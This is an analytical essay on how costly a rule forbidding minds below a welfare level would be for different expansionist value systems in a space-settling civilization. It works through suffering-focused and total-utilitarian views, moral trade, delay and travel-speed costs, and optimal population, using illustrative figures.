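# How Costly Welfare Floors Are for Different Expansionist Value Systems

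## What a welfare floor is and which value systems would have to accept it

A welfare floor is a rule that a civilization spreading through space may not let any mind it creates fall below a stated level of welfare. Expansionists hold values that are better satisfied the more of the universe people or their successors settle and use. Others care above all about preventing suffering, and fear that a larger civilization will contain more of it. A floor might let expansion go ahead on terms both groups could accept. Whether expansionists would agree depends on what they would have to give up, and expansionists want quite different things.

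One early version of the proposal is a one-paragraph comment on *Four focus areas of effective altruism*, an overview by Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2013), of the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The commenter, very probably the British philosopher David Pearce, wondered whether three kinds of utilitarian could agree on a policy for the cosmos. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, preference utilitarians want to satisfy preferences, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. Pearce thought negative utilitarians would accept very different futures so long as nobody creates experience below "hedonic zero", the point at which a moment feels neither good nor bad. He guessed that most preference utilitarians would not mind if everyone's range of moods moved upwards, provided the change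 was made carefully enough. He pictured a sphere of sentient agents, perhaps as large as our local supercluster of galaxies, surrounded by a sea of "hedonium" that would satisfy the classical utilitarians. He put much of this as questions, and ended by asking whether the scenario was too rosy.

Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. EA Forum's *Hedonium*, a wiki entry, traces the word to a 2012 essay by the researcher Carl Shulman, who also named its opposite, dolorium, which produces as much pain as possible. Some writers say "utilitronium" instead, though that word can also cover other things a utilitarian might want to maximize, such as satisfied preferences. Hedonium need not include a person with plans or a biography, which is why many people find the idea repellent and why it divides utilitarians. Pearce (2013), in *Social Media Pre-2014*,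 a collection of Facebook posts, argued that classical utilitarianism requires converting all matter into hedonium, while negative utilitarianism allows a flourishing posthuman civilization. The match with the 2013 comment is one reason to think Pearce wrote both.

### Why people who put suffering first might agree

Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods. Knutsson and Vinding's introduction to these views describes them as a group with no sharp boundary. Negative utilitarianism is the simplest of them. EA Forum's *Negative utilitarianism* defines its standard form as the view that an act is right if and only if it leads to less suffering than any alternative. Weaker versions grant that happiness counts but generally rank reducing suffering above it. Other suffering-focused views are not utilitarian, and combine a duty to reduce suffering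 with rights or with virtues such as compassion. Knutsson and Vinding add that the main focus is usually severe suffering, and much less often discomfort.

People with such views have reasons to fear expansion. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, put the probability that space colonization would cause more suffering than it reduces at about 70%. Settlers might carry wild animals to other planets, where most would die painfully soon after birth. They might run simulations that contain sentient creatures, or build useful software whose components suffer. (Tomasik nevertheless favours letting the expansion happen in return for safeguards.)

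Much of the dispute between the two sides is about the exchange rate between pain and pleasure, meaning how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering. In the 2013 thread, a commenter reported Tomasik's own estimate that, at ordinary rates, the future's expected happiness exceeds its expected suffering by a factor of 2 to 50. Tomasik accepted those bounds but called the ordinary rates insane, since they amount to accepting something like a minute of medieval torture for a few days or weeks of good life. At Tomasik's own rate, the expected future is almost certainly negative. More facts about the future wouldn't settle this, because the two sides already agree on roughly how much happiness and suffering there will be. A floor at hedonic zero avoids the disagreement, because if nothing suffers, there is no suffering to weigh against happiness.

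A strict negative utilitarian is therefore indifferent between all futures that respect such a floor, whether they hold a trillion galaxies of happy minds or none. Knutsson and Vinding describe empty space as already flawless, with nothing missing. But the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, argues that people who only want to minimize bad things have no reason in principle to seek an empty world. They also have practical reasons to cooperate, including that other value systems want to prevent the worst outcomes too.

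Indifference also depends on the floor being maintained. One participant in the 2013 thread thought this would be easy enough, because a superintelligent "singleton" (a single agent or governing structure with control over everything) could guarantee a minimum standard of living for everyone ever born or created. Another replied that nobody can count on a singleton arising, or on its being friendly if it does. That objection seems right, and it affects how much a promise of a floor is worth to the people who ask for it. One can work out separately how much expansionists would have to give up if the floor were maintained.

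### Four floors and one climber

"No mind below a stated level" does not specify the level or whether it applies to moments or whole lives. Four versions cover most of what people mean. The *zero floor* forbids any moment of experience that is worse than neutral. The *extreme-suffering floor* forbids only suffering beyond a stated intensity. The *whole-life floor* forbids lives that contain more bad than good, but allows bad moments within good lives. The *raised floor* requires that no mind fall below a stated level well above neutral.

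Take a mountaineer who enjoys life, falls one afternoon, and spends an hour on a ledge with a shattered leg before rescue comes. The following numbers are invented and serve only as illustration. Suppose that an ordinary waking hour of this life is worth +2, with 0 as neutral, and that the hour on the ledge is worth −90. Over some 400,000 waking hours the good adds up to about 800,000 points, against 90 points of bad. The life passes the whole-life floor with almost nothing to notice. It fails the zero floor because of that one hour. If the extreme-suffering floor sits at −50, it fails that as well. Small changes to the story change the verdicts:

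| The climber's life | Extreme-suffering floor (at −50) | Whole-life floor | Zero floor | Raised floor (at +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good life, one hour of agony (−90) | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| Good life, one cold and sore hour (−5) | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Good life, injury felt only as a dip in mood (+0.5) | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Never hurt, but slightly miserable throughout (−1) | passes | fails | fails | fails |

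Let w(t) be the climber's welfare at time t. The zero floor requires w(t) ≥ 0 at every moment, and the raised floor requires w(t) ≥ r at every moment, for some r well above zero. The extreme-suffering floor requires w(t) ≥ −s at every moment, where s is the intensity at which suffering becomes extreme. The whole-life floor limits no single moment and requires only that the sum of w(t) over the life is not negative. Any life that passes the raised floor passes the zero floor, and any life that passes the zero floor passes the other two. A life can pass either of those two milder floors and fail the other, as the first and last rows of the table show. Moving from either milder floor to the zero floor, and from there to the raised floor, only removes options, so it can never lower the cost to a given value system. Which of the two milder floors costs more depends on the value system.

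Different people would ask for different floors. A strict negative utilitarian needs the zero floor. Knutsson and Vinding cite the philosopher Thomas Hurka's objection that, on this view, a world of billions of ecstatically happy people is worse than nothing if one of them has a brief toothache. Hurka called the implication absurd. Someone whose concern is severe suffering can agree with Hurka about the toothache and ask only for the extreme-suffering floor.

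Knutsson and Vinding report that in 1979 Ohlsson proposed a rule similar to the extreme-suffering floor, a categorical ban on benefiting people with acceptable lives if someone else would die, suffer unbearably or be degraded as a result. The ban is wider than the floor because it covers death and degradation, but narrower because it covers only harm to someone else. It would not apply to the climber, whose agony benefited only the climber. Knutsson and Vinding also give weight to whether the victim accepts the suffering, and a climber might well say afterwards that the mountains were worth it. None of the four floors makes an exception for consent. Adding one would make a floor easier to accept for people who value risk and self-direction, but the exception would apply only to minds able to consent, which leaves out most animals.

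The whole-life floor is closest to how people ordinarily judge. A participant in the 2013 thread pointed out that people willingly have children knowing that their lives will contain some pain, and do not favour euthanasia for a pet whose painful injury is easy to treat. For the suffering-focused side it is a weak guarantee, because it permits any amount of agony as long as each victim has enough good hours to make up for it.

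For strict negative utilitarians, a raised floor adds nothing to the zero floor. Pearce is again the obvious source of demand for a raised floor. A 2025 post on his website, HedWeb, calls for replacing pain with "smart neuroprostheses and/or gradients of bliss". Neuroprostheses are devices that would take over pain's protective role. With gradients of bliss, a mind would still feel better or worse as things went well or badly, but its worst moments would be pleasant, like the dip in mood in the table's third row. According to the EA Forum's *David Pearce*, Pearce insists that this project is compatible with diverse values.

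A raised floor could also serve as a safety margin for people who are unsure where neutral lies, an uncertainty that is conceptual as well as a matter of measurement error. Knutsson and Vinding reject the idea of a neutral line with good experience above it. They divide quality of life into flawed and flawless, where flawless means free of every disturbance and every frustrated preference, and they suspect that people rarely or never reach it. On their view, a floor set at flawless would rule out nearly every life anyone has lived, including the climber's good years. Pearce's zero floor is far milder, and it depends on the assumption that ordinary contentment is above the neutral line.

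### The floor as a trade

Pearce had in mind the kind of deal that the philosopher Toby Ord calls moral trade. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines this as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In Ord's example, Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks animals do not matter morally, while Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animal suffering. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to the poor, and each regards the result as an improvement. The deal works because giving up meat is a small sacrifice for Paul and matters a lot to Victoria.

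A welfare floor could have the same structure, with the expansionist in Paul's place. The suffering-focused side might offer to support expansion, or to stop opposing it. But Ord points out that a party will refuse any arrangement it ranks below what would happen without a deal. The other side must therefore offer the expansionist at least enough to make up for what the floor takes away. An expansionist who loses almost nothing can accept the floor for very little in return, but if the floor takes away most of what the expansionist hoped for, the other side may be unable to offer enough.

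### Five kinds of expansionist

Pearce's comment dealt only with utilitarians. Many people who want life to spread through space are not utilitarians, and a floor would bind them too. Most expansionist views fall into five families, though people often combine them.

Total utilitarians hold that an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, with suffering counted as negative. A former total utilitarian, writing in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023), recalls concluding from this that the absence of sentience is tragic and that we ought to create a population as large and as happy as possible.

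People who value diversity would rather have many kinds of minds and cultures than endless copies of the best kind. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest how many kinds of minds there could be in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, where they describe biological minds as a small corner of the space of possible minds. In *Infinite in All Directions* (1988), the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a principle of maximum diversity, according to which the universe is as interesting as possible, and he expected this diversity to bring stress and tragedy.

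A third family of value systems favors spreading wild nature and the evolution that produced it. In *The Millennial Project*, which Tomasik quotes as an epigraph, Marshall Savage imagines people carrying a "green fire-brand" from star to star until forests grow in places that had always been sterile. Savage thinks it would be a crime to turn away from this task.

Others care about the continuity of humanity. They want people who are recognizably our descendants to keep existing and to carry on what earlier generations began. Elon Musk's *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species* (2017) presents settlement beyond Earth as the alternative to eventual extinction. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who was not writing about space, argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what we value today depends on our confidence that others will live on after us.

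People who hold the last family of value systems want future beings to create freely and to remake themselves and their worlds without anyone fixing the result in advance. Max More's *Extropian Principles*, a transhumanist manifesto of the early 1990s, listed boundless expansion alongside self-transformation and spontaneous order. People with these values may object to a welfare floor simply because it is a rule, whatever it forbids.

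A floor that forbids pain could rule out nearly everything valued by an expansionist who wants to spread forests full of predators and parasites, but nothing valued by one who wants only hedonium, which contains no pain. For each family of value systems, the question is how much of what it values, by its own standards, it would lose under each of the four floors.

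## How to measure what a floor costs a value system

The value cost of a floor, c, is the fraction of an expansionist's hoped-for gain from expansion that the floor removes. It is a fraction because no common unit, such as happy lives or living species, could measure the loss for every kind of expansionist.

c = 1 − V(best future with the floor) / V(best future without it)

V is value on the expansionist's own scale, where no expansion is worth zero. If the best future is worth 100 without the floor and 95 with it, the cost c is 0.05, or 5%. The cost cannot be negative, because a floor only removes options, and it cannot exceed 1, because an expansionist who dislikes every permitted future can choose not to expand.

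### What the numbers mean

*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, defines the value of a future through gambles. Suppose a person can choose either a future F for certain or a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. The value of F is the p at which the person thinks the two options are equally good. If F is worth 95 out of 100, the person thinks it is as good as a 95% chance of the best feasible future and a 5% chance of extinction. The best feasible future is what humanity would achieve at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

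With "no expansion" in place of extinction, a value cost of 5% means that the expansionist is indifferent between certain expansion under the floor and a gamble with a 95% chance of the unconstrained future and a 5% chance of no expansion. At a value cost of 50%, the gamble's two outcomes would be equally likely.

Setting the zero point of the value scale at "no expansion" instead of extinction matters for people with modest aims, but makes no practical difference to someone who wants as much as possible of a universe with billions of reachable galaxies. Suppose, for illustration, that someone values extinction at 0, a good life for humanity around the Sun at 0.8, and unconstrained expansion at 1. A floor that lowers the value of expansion to 0.98 removes 2% of the total value measured from extinction, but 10% of what expansion would have added. The 10% is the relevant figure because the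 floor applies only to expansion.

The gamble tests how good someone thinks the futures are, and a person can think two prospects equally good but still think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives. The test works only for people whose rankings are complete and reasonably consistent. It gives no value cost for someone who cannot say whether a galaxy of forests is better or worse than a galaxy of cities, or for someone who would refuse the gamble at any odds short of certainty.

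The measure doesn't require comparing one person's values with another's. A value scale, like a temperature scale, has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. Setting the zero at "no expansion" leaves only the unit to choose, and the choice doesn't affect the result, because multiplying every value by a thousand leaves the ratio in the formula unchanged. A total utilitarian and a lover of wilderness can therefore each state a value cost without agreeing on how many happy minds are worth one rainforest.

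The formula doesn't determine whether the utilitarian's 5% matters more than the wilderness lover's 5%. That would require a common scale, and the choice of scale can change which option is better. Forethought's essay compares a cautious option, which mostly leads to a pleasant but limited future, with an ambitious one that has a 70% chance of a near-best future and a 10% chance of a terrible one. The cautious option is far better if the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is set equal for all views, but the ambitious option is far better under another reasonable method, which matches the views up in pairs.

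### When a floor binds, and what it then costs

A floor binds if it forbids something the expansionist would otherwise have chosen. Its cost depends on how much worse the best permitted alternative is by the expansionist's values, so the number of options it forbids is a poor guide. A floor could outlaw almost every possible kind of mind and cost nothing, as long as the kind the expansionist most wants is still allowed. A floor that outlaws only one kind could be very costly if the expansionist values that kind far more than the next best.

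Forethought thinks such gaps are likely because the value of different uses of resources is probably "fat-tailed", with a few uses producing far more than the rest. The evidence is thin but suggestive. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If the floor forbids the best use of a galaxy and the second-best use is half as good, the value cost is 50%.

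A floor can impose costs in five ways. This section illustrates them with an expansionist who wants to fill the galaxies with mountaineers and has to accept the zero floor. All the numbers are invented.

| Part of the cost | What happens to the mountaineers | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Goods excluded | Some achievements require real pain, and nobody can have them any more | 3% |
| Poorer substitutes | Climbers who cannot suffer replace climbers who could, and the expansionist values their climbs a little less | 2% |
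| Compliance | Each settlement spends resources on checking that nobody suffers | 1% |
| Delay | Expansion waits a million years until people understand suffering well enough | 0.02% |
| Dislike of the rule | The expansionist thinks less of any civilization with compulsory safety rules, whatever happens in it | 1% |

The total is about 7%. Adding the parts is nearly accurate when they are small, but large parts require multiplying the fractions of value that remain. If compliance took half of all resources and the substitutes were half as good as the originals, a quarter of the value would remain, a loss of 75%.

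The last three parts can arise even if the floor does not bind, unlike the first two. For example, someone who wants only hedonium may still have to pay inspectors to confirm that nothing suffers. Compliance also covers changes to the workforce, such as the extra computation that painless workers may need. Dislike of the rule is the hardest part to estimate from outside. One way to isolate it is to ask the expansionist to compare two futures with identical contents, one that people chose freely and one that a floor forced on them.

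### Linear and bounded values

The compliance part depends heavily on how value grows with resources. Forethought calls a view linear if, at large scales, each parcel of resources adds to total value independently of the others. Total utilitarianism is the standard example. On a linear view, twice as many galaxies are twice as good, so using 1% of all resources for compliance reduces value by 1%.

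Other people have values with diminishing returns. They care a great deal that some flourishing civilizations exist beyond the Sun, but the billionth adds little. If there is a limit that total value can never exceed, the view is bounded. The reachable universe contains roughly 10²² stars. Here is what losing 1% of them would cost under three invented value functions, where R is the number of settled star systems beyond our own:

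| Value function | Type | Cost of losing 1% of resources |
|---|---|---|
| V = R | linear | 1% |
| V = ln(1 + R) | diminishing, no upper limit | about 0.02% |
| V = R / (R + 1) | bounded | about 1 part in 10²⁴ |

The bounded expansionist in the last row could give up much more than 1%. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a division in which people with common-sense values keep the Milky Way and total utilitarians take every other accessible galaxy. Each group gets a future close to the best possible by its own standards. Under the bounded function above, an expansionist who kept only the Milky Way's hundred billion or more stars would lose at most about one part in a hundred billion of the achievable value.

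However, many bounded views are linear in practice. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, including whatever distant aliens do, humanity can affect only a tiny part of the value curve, and Forethought points out that the curve is almost straight over such a short stretch. Losing 1% of resources then again loses about 1% of the value humanity could add. The loss is negligible only if the limit applies to humanity's own contribution and is low enough for humanity to come near it.

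Mixed views fall between those whose value grows linearly with resources and those whose value reaches its limit early. If 30% of the value someone hopes for grows linearly and the rest reaches its limit early, losing 1% of resources reduces the total value by about 0.3%.

Having bounded values does not help when the floor excludes the valued goods themselves. Someone who would be satisfied with a thousand wild planets loses everything if no wild planet is allowed, and no amount of extra resources can make up for it. In this case the resource-equivalent cost, meaning the extra resources needed to make up for the loss, is not linked to the value cost as it is on a linear view, where a value cost of 7% requires about 7.5% more resources and a value cost of 75% requires four times as many.

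### The price of waiting

A civilization that promises a floor might have to wait before it expands, for example to find out which physical systems can suffer. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) gives the best-known estimate of the loss from waiting. It considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxy groups that includes our own, and gives it 10¹³ stars. It assumes that computers powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations per second. On these assumptions, every century of delay forgoes about 10³⁸ human lives, or about 10²⁹ for every second. If only biological humans count, with ten billion around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives per second.

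Yet Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should not hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay removes only a small fraction of what they could support. A one-percentage-point increase in the chance that expansion ever happens would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The value cost is also a fraction, so the enormous absolute numbers largely cancel out.

The expansion of space permanently carries galaxies out of reach. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) gives a more careful estimate of the fraction lost. About 20 billion galaxies are still within reach of something travelling at the speed of light, and some three of them slip away each year, or about one part in five billion. A linear view therefore loses around 0.000002% from a century's delay, 0.02% from a million years, and 1% from 50 million years. The loss becomes severe only at a billion years,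 when it reaches about 20%.

These figures assume the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy accelerates the expansion of space until it becomes exponential. If dark energy instead grows stronger, it could tear galaxies and even atoms apart, and a civilization would have less time to spare. If the expansion stops accelerating, there is no fixed limit on how many galaxies remain reachable. Ord reports that the measurements fit the standard model but do not yet rule out the alternatives.

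Waiting also uses up time. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, represents the future as a curve of value per year, so that total value is the area under the curve. A short delay pushes the whole curve later. If civilization ends on a fixed date, for instance because usable energy runs out, the delay replaces some years at the end with years like the present:

loss ≈ (value per year at the end − value per year now) × length of the delay

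If a civilization would spend 100 billion years at a steady peak and its end date is fixed, a million-year delay loses about 0.001% of its time at that peak (both numbers are invented). If the delay also moves the end later, as it might if a technology not yet invented destroys the civilization, this loss disappears. Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that nobody knows enough about how progress and extinction are connected to say which case applies. Either way, the loss is small next to almost any compliance cost that a linear expansionist might face.

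### The price of going slowly

Permanently slower travel loses much more value than a late start. Suppose the floor makes every wave of settlement 1% slower, perhaps because each new colony must pass an inspection before it sends out ships. If we ignore cosmic expansion, the settlers will have travelled 99% as far in every direction after any given time. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so they will have reached 0.99³ ≈ 0.970 of the space they otherwise would have, a loss of about 3%. For a linear view, this is as bad as starting about 150 million years late.

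According to Ord, the cube rule still holds in an expanding universe if ships keep up their speed, so travelling at a tenth of the speed of light brings only a thousandth as much matter within reach. But expansion gradually slows any ship that coasts, and launching such ships at lower speeds seems to reduce their reach by more than the cube rule implies. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes self-copying probes designed for three speeds. A LessWrong page on the paper, *what are the claims arguments made in eternity in six hours*, lists 4.13 billion reachable galaxies at 99% of the speed of light, 762 million at 80%, and 116 million at 50%. If the cube rule held, the 99% figure would imply about 530 million galaxies at 50%. The estimate of 3% is therefore probably too low for probes that coast most of the way.

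A floor does not have to slow settlers down, though. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a payload of 30 grams and estimate that launching probes towards the entire reachable universe would take about six hours of the Sun's energy output. At a given speed, a probe's launch mass is proportional to its payload. If monitoring equipment doubled the payload, keeping the same speed would take roughly twice the energy, or about twelve hours of the Sun's output. Probes could also travel at full speed to claim distant galaxies and create no minds there until the checks were complete. A linear expansionist should therefore much prefer a floor that governs what settlers do on arrival to one that limits how fast they travel, and competition between settlers would strengthen that preference.

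### The best future or the expected one

So far V has stood for the best feasible future, but nobody can count on getting that. In *Convergence and Compromise*, the philosopher William MacAskill, one of its two authors, estimates that the expected value of the future is 5–10% of what it could be, assuming that humanity survives. His earlier estimate was below 1%. Both are personal judgements about the value of the future on whichever moral view is correct. An expansionist with unusual values and little power might expect less.

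An expansionist can use the expected future in the formula instead of the best one, which may raise or lower the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the best feasible future is worth 100, that the floor would reduce it to 80 (a value cost of 20%), and that the future the expansionist expects without a floor is worth 8.

| Effect of the floor on the expected future | Value without the floor | Value with the floor | Value cost |
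|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the same proportion as from the best future | 8 | 6.4 | 20% |
| Forbids things that nobody was going to create anyway | 8 | 8 | 0% |
| Forbids half of the few things that were going well | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Prevents suffering worth −4 and removes goods worth 1 | 8 | 11 | −37.5% |

The cost of a floor can be negative, as in the last row, when it is measured against the expected future, because other people partly shape that future and may be careless or cruel. A floor that restrains them can benefit even an expansionist who would never have asked for one. The cost cannot be negative when it is measured against the best feasible future, because someone who counts suffering as bad would already have excluded pointless suffering from that future.

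The size of the gain depends on how heavily suffering counts. In a footnote to *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) tentatively estimates that, after allowing for uncertainty between moral views, bads such as suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as goods such as happiness. At those weights, if 1% of all resources went to producing suffering as efficiently as the best uses produce happiness, the harm would equal 4–10% of the value of the best feasible future. That is about as much as MacAskill expects the whole future to be worth.

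Some bounded views are even more sensitive to small amounts of bad. Forethought describes one that sets separate limits on the total value of goods and the total disvalue of bads, and that reaches half of each limit with a single star system. On this view, if one part in 10²² of a universe-wide civilization is bad, the future loses more than half of its achievable value. A zero floor therefore costs someone with this view little or nothing relative to the best feasible future, and it is worth a great deal relative to any realistic future. The realistic comparison is the relevant one for deciding whether to accept a floor, because refusing it would not bring about the best feasible future.

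## Total utilitarians: when the best use of resources already contains no suffering

For total utilitarians, any moment of suffering lowers total welfare in itself. They have a reason to allow it only if it produces a greater benefit elsewhere, for instance because pain teaches a mind to avoid injury or drives it to work harder. They would remove any other suffering even without a floor. The zero floor therefore forbids nothing that total utilitarians want for its own sake.

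Hedonium is the simplest example. A universe full of it contains no suffering, so its supporters would give up nothing under the zero floor except the resources needed to comply. The same is true of the two milder floors.

### Pleasure and pain per joule

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, the 2012 essay that introduced the word hedonium, Shulman compared H, the pleasure per joule that the most efficient pleasure-producing hardware would yield, with D, the pain per joule that the most efficient pain-producing hardware would yield. Shulman's default expectation, "by symmetry", was that H = D. For humans, the worst pains may well be stronger than the best pleasures. Shulman's evolutionary explanation was that a deadly injury ends all of an animal's chances to reproduce, while a single sex act adds only a little to them. People who design minds from scratch would not have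 to copy this imbalance, and Shulman saw no obstacle to pleasures far more intense than ours.

Knutsson (2017) replied that nobody can assess the claim until someone says what a unit of pleasure or pain is. The question of whether a joule could produce more "fearons" (units of fear) or more "pridons" (units of pride) has no answer until those units are defined, and Knutsson thinks the same may be true of H and D. One proposal in the literature is to count just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in pleasure or pain that a subject can detect. That might work for people reporting moderate pains in a laboratory, but it is unclear what it means for a fish, and even less clear for hardware that nobody has built. Building a machine to produce as many such differences as possible might also seem like cheating, because the machine would reach a huge count without feeling anything very strongly.

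Knutsson also pointed out that H and D describe finished hardware and leave out the cost and difficulty of making it. Even if H = D, hardware for pain might be cheaper or easier to make than hardware for pleasure.

This dispute makes little difference to how much a total utilitarian who controls the resources would lose under the zero floor. Even if D were ten times H, hedonium would still be the best thing to build. Nor does it matter if there is no exchange rate between pleasure and pain, since neither of the futures being compared contains any pain. The resources needed to build pleasure hardware mostly cancel out, because the total utilitarian would use them with or without a floor. They matter only if the most efficient design suffers at some point, perhaps while it starts up or breaks down. If a painless design needed 1% more resources (an invented figure), the total utilitarian would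 lose about 1% of the achievable value.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* raises a deeper challenge by questioning whether the assumption of symmetry is justified. On some views that go back to Epicurus, the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. The reply cites the meditator Roger Thisdell, who reports many states of unusually intense bliss but denies that pleasure exists as a positive. If that is right, H is zero and a galaxy of hedonium is worth no more than an empty one. A total utilitarian who became convinced of this would stop being an expansionist and would lose nothing by accepting a floor.

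Both critics stress that producing pleasure efficiently is different from producing intense pleasure. The hardware that yields the most pleasure per joule might run a few ecstatic minds or a vast number of faintly contented ones. Knutsson calls it an open question whether concentrating pleasure in a few minds gives a larger sum than spreading it across many. Either arrangement satisfies the zero floor. A raised floor would forbid the faintly contented minds, and if those are the most efficient, it could greatly reduce total pleasure.

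### The most efficient level of welfare

The cost of a raised floor depends on how welfare grows with resources. Let R be the total amount of resources, r the amount that each mind uses, and w(r) the welfare of a mind that uses r. If all minds get the same amount, there are R/r of them, and total welfare is

(R / r) × w(r) = R × w(r)/r

R is fixed, so the total utilitarian chooses the r that maximizes w(r)/r, welfare per unit of resources. If w(r) is negative, so is the ratio, and leaving the resources unused would be better. The zero floor therefore never binds in this model, whatever the shape of w.

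If the best r lies between the extremes, it satisfies w′(r) = w(r)/r, where w′(r) is the welfare one more unit of resources would add to an existing mind. If that unit would add more than the average unit does, the plan should have fewer, richer minds, and if it would add less, the plan should have more, poorer ones. *Optimal longevity of a dynasty* (Nakano and Nishimura, 2024) uses the same condition for people who share a fixed resource equally.

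Suppose that w(r) = ln(r/s), where s is the amount of resources that gives a mind a neutral life. Welfare is then zero at r = s, and each doubling of resources adds the same amount. Setting the derivative of w(r)/r to zero gives

(1 − ln(r/s)) / r² = 0, so ln(r/s) = 1 and r = e·s ≈ 2.7 s

If a mind's welfare is the natural logarithm of its resources relative to a neutral life, the best plan gives every mind about 2.7 times the resources of a neutral life, for a welfare of 1 each. *Logarithms and Total Utilitarianism* works through an example with 100 units of resources, where a neutral life takes one unit. Ten people with ten units each have a total welfare of 23, while 99 people with barely more than one unit each have a total of about 1. The best population is 37 people, with a total of nearly 37.

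Raising the welfare floor to any level up to 1 loses no value, because the total utilitarian would already give every mind at least that much welfare. A higher floor, f, requires s·e^f units of resources per mind and leaves a fraction f·e^(1−f) of the value.

| Raised floor | Resources per mind, in multiples of s | Number of minds, compared with the best plan | Value cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or lower | 2.7 | 100% | 0% |
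| 1.5 | 4.5 | 61% | 9% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 37% | 26% |
| 3 | 20 | 14% | 59% |
| 5 | 148 | 2% | 91% |

A floor of 1.1 removes only about 0.5% of the value, since minds with slightly more resources than the optimum are almost as efficient. Each further increase in the floor takes more extra resources to offset, because welfare grows only with the logarithm of a mind's resources. The total utilitarian would need about 36% more resources to make up for a floor of 2, and about two and a half times as many to make up for a floor of 3.

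The evidence for a logarithm is that self-reported happiness rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of income, both within and between countries. This is weak evidence about future minds, and other functions give very different results. One commenter on the essay noticed that the result depends on the logarithm being negative for small amounts. Each mind needs s units of resources just to reach neutral, which favours creating fewer minds and giving each one more resources. The table below sets s = 1 where there is a neutral level above zero.

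| Welfare function | Best plan | Cost of a floor at 1 | Cost of a floor at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r − 1 | one enormous mind | 0% | 0% |
| ln(r) | minds with welfare 1 | 0% | 26% |
| ln(1 + r) | as many small minds as possible | 42% | 69% |
| √r | as many small minds as possible | near 100% if minds can be tiny | near 100% if minds can be tiny |

Which row applies depends on what minds need. Another commenter imagined an infancy that uses resources but has no value in itself. If people are just as happy late in life as early, the best plan is to have a few people with very long lives, which spreads the resources used in infancy over more good years. Friendship could instead favor having many people. If people make each other's lives worth living without using physical resources, it may be best to keep adding friends until each has barely enough to survive.

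A utilitarian who wants whole persons, with memories and plans, probably has to spend a large fixed amount of resources on each mind, and so can accept a fairly high floor with little loss of total welfare. Hedonium may need almost no fixed resources per mind, which would put its supporters nearer the bottom of the table. But if engineers could use few extra resources to link a million faint pleasures into one mind that feels their sum, each mind would pass the floor and total welfare would hardly change. Whether that is possible is the stacking question again, and it also depends on what counts as one mind.

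### The Repugnant Conclusion under fixed resources

The bottom half of that table is a source of what philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion, Derek Parfit's 1984 name for the claim that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with very good lives. Arrhenius and Campbell, in *The Problem of Optimal Population Size*, compare ten billion people per generation whose lives are barely worth living with one billion whose lives are very good. Most people would prefer the one billion, but classical utilitarianism can favour the ten billion because it counts only total welfare. A raised floor forbids acting on the Repugnant Conclusion, and the value cost measures how much a total utilitarian would have gained by doing so.

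Arrhenius and Campbell define the optimal population as the one that maximizes value given the available resources. Economists in this field once took the relevant value to be economic output, but most people now take it to be wellbeing. Limited resources can keep the Repugnant Conclusion from arising in practice. In the logarithmic example, spreading 100 units of resources over 99 people is a very poor use of them by utilitarian standards.

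The theoretical problem remains, as several commenters on the logarithm essay insisted, because the Repugnant Conclusion is a claim about which population is better, whether or not anyone can create it. A different moral theory can't easily avoid it either. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, note that formal proofs show any theory that escapes it must give up some other principle. Most people would want to keep the principles that could be given up, such as the principle that a population is better if everyone in it is better off.

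Someone deciding whether to accept a welfare floor needs to know only what is feasible. On Earth, resources may not be fixed, because more people means more workers. In one commenter's counterexample, total resources equal the population plus its square root, so everyone lives just above neutral, yet each additional person raises total welfare. The matter and energy within reach of space settlers, however, do not grow with their numbers. The fixed-resource model therefore fits a civilization that has finished settling better than it fits any economy so far.

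Some utilitarians reject the Repugnant Conclusion by counting only the part of each person's welfare that exceeds a critical level, α. In the logarithmic example, this raises the best level of welfare from 1 to 1 + α. With α = 1, a floor of 2 doesn't reduce the maximum achievable value, while a floor of 3 reduces it by 26%.

Critical-level utilitarians may also want less expansion. Nakano and Nishimura model a dynasty in which each generation inherits capital from the last, and ask how many generations there should be if all of them count equally. With one set of parameter values the answer is 117, but a tiny increase in how strongly output responds to capital makes it infinite. Someone who finds the finite answer plausible for our own future has less to gain from settling more of the universe, so they would also lose less from a welfare floor.

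### When the floor binds other people too

Total utilitarians are unlikely to control everything, and whoever controls the rest may cause suffering without wanting it, because they do not care enough to stop. Tomasik points out that many brilliant people eat meat although they know how much suffering this causes, and expects that superintelligent minds could be just as indifferent.

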